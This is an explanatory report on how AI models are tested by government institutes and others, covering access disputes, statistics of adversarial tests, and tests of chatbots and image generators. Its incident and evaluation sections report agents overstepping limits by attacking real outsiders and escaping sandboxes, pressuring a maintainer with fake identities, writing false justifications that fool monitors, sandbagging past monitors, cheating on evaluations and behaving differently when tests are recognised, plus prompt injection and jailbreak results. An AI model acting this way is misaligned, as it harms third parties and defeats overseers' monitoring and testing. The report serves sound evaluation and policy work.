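Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It could have been longer or shorter, since nobody has published the date of the request or of its withdrawal. Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly (2026) asked them about it for *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, and British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1.

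Accounts also differ on how binding the request was. The Telegraph describes a request to developers, while Bloomberg describes a policy requiring White House approval first. A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That seems inconsistent with AISI's record of testing models before release, unless US agencies had previously finished their own tests early enough that Britain did not notice.

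Once the companies had launched their models on 22 September, AISI's staff could presumably use them as any customer can. But the staff would have lacked access to the versions without safeguards, and time before the launch to report problems.

Narayan credited talks with the US government for the return of access, and said a summit with King Charles III had brought ministers and technology executives together. He told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His announcement named only one model, so it left open whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

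Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on early access. They suggest that it help set the requirements for private British firms that test AI. They also suggest that it build on Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which institutes in several countries, including the United States, already use. These steps would make AISI more useful regardless of US policy. They would not replace early access, because outside testers, even with better software, cannot examine a model that the developer keeps to itself.

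### What developers still control

Even when access works as intended, the developer makes most of the decisions that determine what a test can find, starting with which version of the model the testers receive. Suppose they receive a copy on 10 March and the developer keeps training the model until 25 March. If the extra training makes the model better at planning attacks, the results will apply to a weaker model than the one the public gets. To reveal such a change, the developer could record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights do, when it supplies the model and again when it releases it. The fingerprint would not cover the filters around the model, though, and somebody would have to check that the company calculated it honestly.

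The developer also sets the time allowed, and a new model's most worrying abilities may be ones that no existing test covers.

Publication matters most to people who were not involved in the test. If an institute has published seven reassuring reports, a reader cannot tell whether it also withheld others that a developer objected to. A developer can reasonably ask testers not to describe a flaw until it is repaired, but outsiders cannot distinguish this from a request made in bad faith. AISI does publish unwelcome results, such as its finding that an OpenAI model had solved a difficult cyberattack test in about five hours, to which OpenAI responded publicly.

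Developers can also use other testers. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, promising internal controls, audits and evaluations by third parties. The president called this self-policing (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and they aim to have a committee of independent directors review their compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

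Private evaluators can add skill and staff that governments lack, but developers can limit their access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked in the Associated Press story what role would remain for government testers if companies hire their own. One answer is that government testers can run tests that depend on secret knowledge, such as details of how foreign states attack computer networks. Another is that a developer cannot replace a public institute with a friendlier one, although it can deny the institute access.

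### Why some still prefer agreements

Compulsory testing is an alternative to these limited agreements, but its opponents worry that developers would share less information. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that companies may stop sharing if what they disclose to CAISI can trigger enforcement. Testers under a voluntary agreement get models without safeguards and access to internal prototypes. A developer that saw them as adversaries might give them only what the law required.

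Agreements are also easier to change than statutes. NIST presents the flexibility of CAISI's agreements as a way to keep up with AI, and a statute that listed the required tests could be out of date within a year. People who distrust the current administration have a political reason to prefer agreements too, since an official who can forbid a release could use that power against a company the president dislikes. Conner shares this fear but wants Congress to write rules for restricting models, with public disclosure and review by the courts.

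The case against agreements is that they are least reliable when they matter most, because developers have the strongest reason to shorten a test when they are in a close race and to withhold a model when it is alarming. A commentary in War on the Rocks treats the restrictions on Anthropic as proof that the voluntary approach is failing, and calls for the kind of body that the June order was written to avoid. The British parliamentary committee that asked for statutory access to models reached a similar view.

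The Atlantic Council's proposal tries to keep the benefits of both. CAISI would review models for safety, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau could restrict a model only after CAISI had made a written finding. Reviews would not be triggered by what companies volunteer. Separating the two jobs would mean that any ban came with written reasons, though perhaps not published ones. Companies would still have reason to be cautious, because the finding might rest on a model they had handed over. A trigger that officials can observe, such as the amount of computing power used in training, would help more, because a developer could not avoid review by withholding information.

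Deciding whether to require testing by law is harder for Britain because no major developer is based there. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a company could respond by launching there late or not at all. A law might also help a company that wanted to cooperate, because if Washington asked it to withhold a model, it could reply that British law required it to share the model, though this might not persuade the White House.

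### External evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice

Under the EU's Code, developers appoint outside testers, who don't have to work for a government. Signatories agree to run their own evaluations and to have independent evaluators examine a model for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The evaluators must know the subject, have experience testing models, keep the material secure and agree to protect commercial secrets.

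One of two exceptions lets a developer skip the external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than another model whose risks are already known to be acceptable. This makes sense for a smaller and cheaper version of a model that has passed a full assessment, since a second round of tests would probably find little. But the developer makes the comparison using its own evaluations, which external evaluators are meant to check.

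The other exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and it must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This situation is realistic because few organisations can test for biological or nuclear dangers. But the developer also judges who is qualified, so it could set the bar so high that no one meets it. The AI Office can question the decision when it reads the developer's report on the model, if its staff know the field well enough to name someone the developer overlooked.

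The Code goes further than the American and British agreements in one respect, because a signatory has to justify not using outside evaluators, while CAISI and AISI need a developer's consent to test a model. It is also less exposed to disputes like the one in September, because an American developer could meet the commitment by hiring an American evaluator such as METR. A White House request to keep models from foreign governments therefore need not delay a European launch. European officials could then read an outside assessment, but their own staff would not have tested the model.

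## How an adversarial test is designed, run and counted

Government institutes, private evaluators and developers follow roughly the same steps when they test an AI system by attacking it. They name a harm and decide who might cause it, write tasks that represent it, and set up the model to perform as well as it can. Experts or automated tools then attack the model, and a person or a program grades each attempt. Finally, the testers estimate how often the harm occurs and decide what that rate means.

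### From a harm to a set of tasks

Testers start with a specific harm because it determines whose behaviour they have to imitate. To test whether a criminal could use a model to break into a company, they tell the model to attack and record how far it gets. An agent might also attack a stranger's server on its own initiative, and to test for that they give it an ordinary task and watch whether it goes beyond that task.

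To study the first danger, AISI initially questioned models in chat, then set them "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute adapted public puzzles for these challenges. AISI later built its own simulated networks, called cyber ranges, because the puzzles were too simple and rarely included the monitoring that real defenders use. One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the full attack would take human experts 20 hours.

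Another drawback of public tests is that the answers may have been in a model's training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new version from 20 more recent flaws. Astra still did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The testing firm Irregular uses real software and hardware without planted flaws. Most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, according to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

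### Bringing out the model's full ability

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. A common cause of the second problem is a low limit on how many tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes, the model can use in one attempt. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the limit on The Last Ones was 100 million tokens, and the model's results were still improving when it reached the limit, so its score was a minimum. AISI has since found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of agents and how fast the most capable models seem to improve.

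Testers respond with larger budgets, better tools and instructions, and versions of the model without safeguards. None of this helps if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, the model could evade the company's monitors. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Retraining a model, which requires access to its weights, may also help.

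### Tests of capability and tests of safeguards

In a capability test, testers remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do. In a safeguard test, they leave some or all of the safeguards on and measure how hard they are to bypass. Testers need to report the two results separately because a developer could quickly improve a filter without changing the model's ability to plan attacks, and someone who stole the weights would get that ability without the filter.

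Safeguard testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% when hostile instructions were hidden in material an agent reads, so the success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. But an attacker can keep trying. If 1,000 attempts each had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 88% of the time. For another test, in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers, OpenAI therefore reports how often the model withstands all of a given number of attempts.

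Other models write many of these attacks. A model trained against one automated attacker might learn to resist only that attacker, so OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker it had kept out of Astra's training. The comparison still favors Astra because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat its older models. These tests also leave out the filters around the finished product, so they measure only one layer of protection.

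Human experts can find flaws that depend on several parts of a product working together. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's specialists at first thought the two flaws they found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers, but worked out how to exploit them after further analysis.

AISI also records how long its experts take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025. But AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. Needing several hours of expert work would deter a casual user much more than a criminal group, and anyone who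 finds such a method can share it.

### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose testers hold 300 conversations with a chatbot and it never gives dangerous advice. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 conversations without a failure is (1 − *p*)^300. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

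A limit of 1% still allows many failures in a popular product. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations, 300 tests will miss the problem 99.7% of the time. With 10 million conversations a day, it will do so about 100 times a day. Testers would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Testers learn much less from rewording one question 300 times than from asking 300 different questions. Adversarial tests deliberately don't resemble real use, because testers concentrate on situations that are likely to go wrong. This finds rare failures sooner, but the resulting failure rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter them.

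### Ten attempts on a simulated network

When some attempts succeed, testers can calculate a Wilson interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. If *p* is the observed share of successes, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the formula is:

limits = (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

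Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. The formula gives (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, for which the formula gives about 31% to 83%. The two ranges overlap widely. If the versions were equally capable, the later one would do at least this well by chance about 18% of the time, given 9 successes in the 20 attempts combined.

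The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly with so few attempts. After ten failures in ten attempts, it gives a range of exactly 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies there is no uncertainty.

Counting the steps a model completes gives more information than counting only complete successes. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that keeps running tests where the estimate is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough.

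A precise success rate matters less when one success is enough to do the damage. Even if the first version's true rate were only 11%, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. This holds only for networks like the simulated one, which had no active defenders and which the model could already access.

### Tests that harmed outsiders

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges by having seven models attack them, in 122 runs in total. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations outside the test.

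In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, although some of the 19 actions had a limited effect outside the test.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. Testers could not apply the Wilson formula directly to these numbers because the runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

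OpenAI said the agents' instructions listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the task description also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. This only partly explains the behaviour, since other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task. AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, because its general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team stopped the runs within an hour of the alert.

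Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Disconnecting the tests from the internet would have prevented AISI's incident and Anthropic's, but testers also need to plan for agents that break out.

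AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access, which it used to grant by default. It is also building controls on which connections agents can make, adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checking that a model can solve each task by the intended route. OpenAI has introduced stricter isolation, encryption of stored copies of Astra, and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a run.

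Monitoring that relies on a model's written reasoning can fail when that reasoning is false. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's own incident, because the model had written a false justification for its actions.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI next built a test that imitated its July incident without connecting any model to the internet. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used a model to write 100 scenarios. In each, an agent faces a difficult cybersecurity challenge, previous attempts have failed, and internet access seems to be on by accident. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the computer and the internet by inventing a reply to every command.

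The researchers set aside the 10 scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early trials and used the other 90 for the main result. They ran each scenario five times, which gave about 450 runs for Astra. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, never did.

If all 450 runs were independent, the Wilson interval for Astra would be about 25% to 34%. But the five runs of each scenario probably tend to end the same way. If they always did, there would in effect be only 90 observations, and the interval would widen to about 21% to 39%. That would still be well above the interval for Sol, about 3% to 13%.

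In the 10 worst scenarios, Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs, but in 4 of 49 after the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions. In the original runs, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action 82% of the time, and each time an automatic message told it to use its best judgement. It treated that message as permission in 44% of runs. Testers commonly use automatic replies like this one, so other tests of agents may have the same problem.

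The researchers had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters, which would probably have blocked much of this behaviour in the product that customers use. However, some runs reached the 200-turn limit before the agent could finish an attack, so the rate might have been higher with a higher limit.

OpenAI's own tests produced the opposite ranking. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results can be right because the scenarios differed. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a note to its system card saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

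### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. If it concludes that the computers and people around it are simulated, it may attack more freely than it would in reality, so the test overstates the danger. It may also behave better than usual if it concludes that the testers are watching for bad behaviour, in which case the test understates the danger.

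Järviniemi and colleagues, also at AISI, found signs of both problems when they ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios like those in the Astra test. They also read the models' written reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Runs in which the model stated that its tools' replies were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Below 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
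| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Below 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Below 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Below 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Below 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Below 10% |

Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model nearly always stated that its surroundings were fake. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

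A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to whether it has noticed a test. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, found that the model mentioned being in such a test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have written about them less. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol did, so the second explanation is harder to rule out in newer models.

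AISI responded mainly by making its simulations more realistic. It gave tools to the model that simulates the computer, to help with details it often got wrong, and let it go back and correct a mistake that the tested model had noticed. In another set of experiments, Järviniemi and colleagues excluded Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

They also recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model has called its surroundings simulated. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. The researchers took a summary of that run from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although by then it usually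 said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. If they had only questioned the model, they would have thought it much safer than it was.

### Graders that err

Some attempts are easy to grade because the model either retrieves the hidden text or doesn't. Deciding whether an agent has deceived someone or given dangerous advice takes judgement, and testers usually have too many transcripts to read them all, so they use another model as the grader. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs, a model that never attacks would appear to attack in 5% of runs, close to the 6.3% that AISI measured for Sol.

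Souly and colleagues repeatedly revised their graders' instructions and had people check the results. The graders flagged none of GPT-5.5's runs, which also suggests that they probably didn't raise false alarms often. But when the researchers' tools analysed whole transcripts, they sometimes missed places where Astra had called its surroundings simulated, because its reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models. The researchers then assessed each message separately.

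Automatic checks can also count cheating as success, because a program that checks only the hidden text will accept it even if the model obtained it by a shortcut the testers did not intend. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers have to read at least some of the transcripts to detect cheating, and AISI has published software that helps them follow an agent's work.

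### Deciding what a result means

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. Unlike its earlier ranges, this one had strong defences and no planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. With only 12 runs, the Wilson interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is still about 76% to 100%.

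The test conditions matter more here than the interval. AISI ran the test without internet access, but a network set-up error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other ways the test was easier than a real attack. No security staff were watching, AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections, and the network was small and had no real users. The models also ran without their usual safeguards.

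The results are therefore evidence of what these models can do once they have a foothold in a network, and much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. They are also a minimum, since a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so an attacker could afford many attempts.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, interpreted the results similarly. He cautioned that they did not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but thought the newest models could perhaps compromise some British company networks without human help. He also expected models with published weights to reach a similar level during 2027, and advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. AISI plans to correct the set-up error and start some runs outside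 the simulated network and others inside it.

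## Testing products already on the market for harm to the public

An authority doesn't need a developer's consent to test a product that anyone can use. Its staff can open an account like any customer, or download the model if the developer has published the weights. They don't get the versions without safeguards or the internal documents that AISI and CAISI receive by agreement, but the developer has no influence over the test questions, the timing or the decision to publish the results.

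### Accounts, questions and downloads

An inspector can test what a companion chatbot, one that acts as a friend or partner, tells children by registering as a 13-year-old and writing like one. The inspector raises subjects such as self-harm or sex at set points in the conversation, records the answers, and then repeats the script from an adult's account to see whether they differ. An adult has to play the child because it would be unethical to put a real child through the script. If the product guesses users' ages from the way they write, an inspector who writes unconvincingly may get the adult version and wrongly conclude that the protection for children doesn't work.

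Italy's data protection authority tested Replika, a companion app. In February 2023, citing those tests and press reports, it found that the app gave children replies unsuitable for their age and ordered the American developer to stop processing Italian users' data.

A second method is to ask the product the same questions in the same words every month. A change in the score then comes from the product. The authority has to keep some of the questions secret so that the developer can't prepare for them.

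Paired questions can reveal discrimination. Suppose an equality body writes 500 CVs and makes a second copy of each, changing only the name, from one common among white Britons to one common among British Pakistanis. It asks a chatbot whether to interview each applicant. In 460 pairs, both copies get the same answer. In the other 40, the chatbot recommends interviewing only the applicant with the white British name 30 times and only the applicant with the British Pakistani name 10 times. An unbiased chatbot would split the 40 roughly evenly, and would produce a split at least this lopsided only about once in 450 tests. The number of pairs with different answers would prove little by itself, because a chatbot may contradict itself that often when it gets exactly the same CV twice.

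AI models are easiest to test when their weights are published. A downloaded copy never changes, nobody can revoke the tester's access to it, and other laboratories can repeat the test on the same file. But the results apply only to the model itself, not to products built on it.

### Chatbots as voting advisers

Before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four popular chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that match voters with parties. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user asked. One chatbot did so in more than 80% of cases.

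The 56% is hard to judge without knowing which voters the testers imitated. PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA had won 62 of the 150 seats at the previous election, so an accurate adviser to a typical electorate would often have recommended one of them. The University of Amsterdam (2025) summary reports a more damaging finding, that the chatbots almost never named several other parties, including the Christian democratic CDA, even when the voter's positions matched the party's perfectly. The chatbots also rarely recommended D66, a liberal party that went on to win the most votes.

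The Dutch privacy watchdog concluded that the developers had not biased the chatbots on purpose and that the errors result from how chatbots work, according to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*. It called on voters not to rely on chatbots, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). With eight days left before the vote, a public warning was probably the only measure that could take effect in time.

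Danish researchers did a similar test using the news site Altinget's questionnaire for Denmark's 2022 election. Every popular chatbot they tried tended to favour certain parties, and the University of Copenhagen (2026) describes the general leaning as centrist or left of centre. The Dutch authority had found a leaning towards the left and the far right. The two tests used different models, questions and years, so they can't show why the patterns differ, but a regulator would be unwise to assume that a result from a neighbouring country applies at home.

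### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate the most advanced Chinese models and publish what it finds. In September 2025, CAISI reported on three models from DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, and compared them with four American models on 19 sets of tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results, three of which concern harm to users.

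To test for hijacking, evaluators gave agents a task in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions to lead them away from it. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on advanced American models. Some of them sent phishing emails, ran malware or passed on the user's login details. NIST's summary gives the ratio without the two underlying rates, so a business can't tell how often its own agent might fail.

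The testers also sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 answered 94% of them and the American models answered 8%, though the 8% applies only to that technique. The gap matters to anyone who builds a public chatbot on R1-0528 without adding filters.

To test for political bias, CAISI used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, and reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. iHLS writes that DeepSeek's answers "consistently" reflected those narratives, but the rates that Ticong (2025) takes from the report in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* are much lower than that word suggests. DeepSeek's models repeated the narratives in 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the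 American models. These rates apply only to questions on sensitive subjects.

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raises the suspicion that CAISI has a political agenda. A later CAISI result is some evidence against this, because it favoured a Chinese model on cost. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, did the same work as DeepSeek's best model for 35% less. Seven months later it reported that DeepSeek's new model, V4 Pro, was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks.

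The V4 Pro evaluation also shows how an authority can check a developer's claims. CAISI ran the model itself on rented processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to confirm that its setup was correct, and it chose its benchmarks before seeing any results. V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old, including Claude Opus 4.6, according to DeepSeek's own figures, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the leaders.

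| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Cyberattack puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond, built by CAISI) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

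V4 Pro nearly matches Opus 4.6 on the public tests but falls well behind on the non-public ones. Developers may train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles public tests, or the non-public tests may measure harder skills.

CAISI combines such scores with a method from school examinations, which estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each task is at the same time. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is:

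chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. On CAISI's published scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

The gap matters for public safety because it indicates how soon anyone will be able to download abilities that only a few companies offer today. Estimates of its size vary. CAISI found that the gap was widening, while the independent index cited by The Decoder showed it holding steady. In July 2026, according to Dagens PS' *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, AISI estimated that the gap had shrunk from between six and ten months in 2025 to about four in some cases. AISI's estimate came from cybersecurity tasks,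 while CAISI's covered five subjects, so both could be right.

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, between its launch on 16 July and the planned publication of its weights by 27 July. They could run only some of their cyber tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 2% to 40%.

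*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The institutes published the assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the model's weights, which was enough time to warn network defenders.

Despite the warnings, businesses across the American economy already use Chinese models widely, and much of this use is hard to track, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

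### When the test itself is a crime

In early 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, mostly women and children, without their consent. Yan (2026) reports in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, admitted it lacked the power to deal with this. An authority could test a chatbot for this fault by asking it for such images, but the request may be illegal.

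Creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without that person's consent has been an offence in the UK since 6 February 2026 (Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026)). Testers can avoid this offence by using photographs of colleagues who agree.

No such consent is possible for sexual images of children. Creating, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse material is a crime in the UK even if a computer generated it, and the existing defences mainly protect the police, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom. A company or charity can therefore lawfully test only whether a model makes sexual images of adults and, separately, whether it makes ordinary images of children. A model that does both could probably make sexual images of children, but the tester can't lawfully confirm this or find out whether a filter would prevent it. The UK government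 argued in a policy paper that developers could not identify when their safeguards failed.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The government says this was an increase of 26,385%, which implies about 13 videos the year before.

The Crime and Policing Bill originally gave ministers a narrow power to authorise tests of "child sexual abuse image-generators", meaning models or programs made or adapted to produce this material. In November 2025 the government replaced it with a broader power that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). Ministers would be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to run the tests (UK government, *New law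 to tackle AI child abuse images at source*).

The bill became law on 29 April 2026 (DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026)). The sections on testing came into force on 29 June, under the Act's own timetable (*Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026)). Ministers must make regulations setting out who may test before anyone is authorised. The UK government's May factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), names no organisation. A charity that generates an illegal image to test a model is not protected by this part of the Act until the regulations cover it.

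The Act also creates a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image-generator, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not in force in August 2026. Once in force, it could apply to a safety tester who retrains a downloaded model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, because retraining might count as "adapting" the model. Section 112 therefore includes it among the offences that the testing defence can cover.

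The scheme lets developers test but does not oblige them to, and some campaigners told the BBC that more was needed (BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*). It provides a defence only under British law, but a tester in London who uses an American chatbot may create an abuse image on a server in the United States. Naming the testers individually slows the process, but an open exemption for "research" would give offenders an excuse.

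### Protection for good-faith researchers

Many tests of released products come from academics, journalists and charities, who have no official status. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers from bypassing safety measures, which red-teamers try to do. The company can close a researcher's account mid-study and, in principle, sue. The US Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it is unclear whether it covers someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias or bad medical advice, since neither is a security flaw in the usual sense.

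Since 2024 a group of AI researchers has asked developers to offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the normal rules for disclosing flaws, such as reporting them privately first. They would also promise not to close these researchers' accounts, or at least to let an independent body hear appeals. Developers could do this without a new law, but they could also withdraw the promises if a study embarrassed them.

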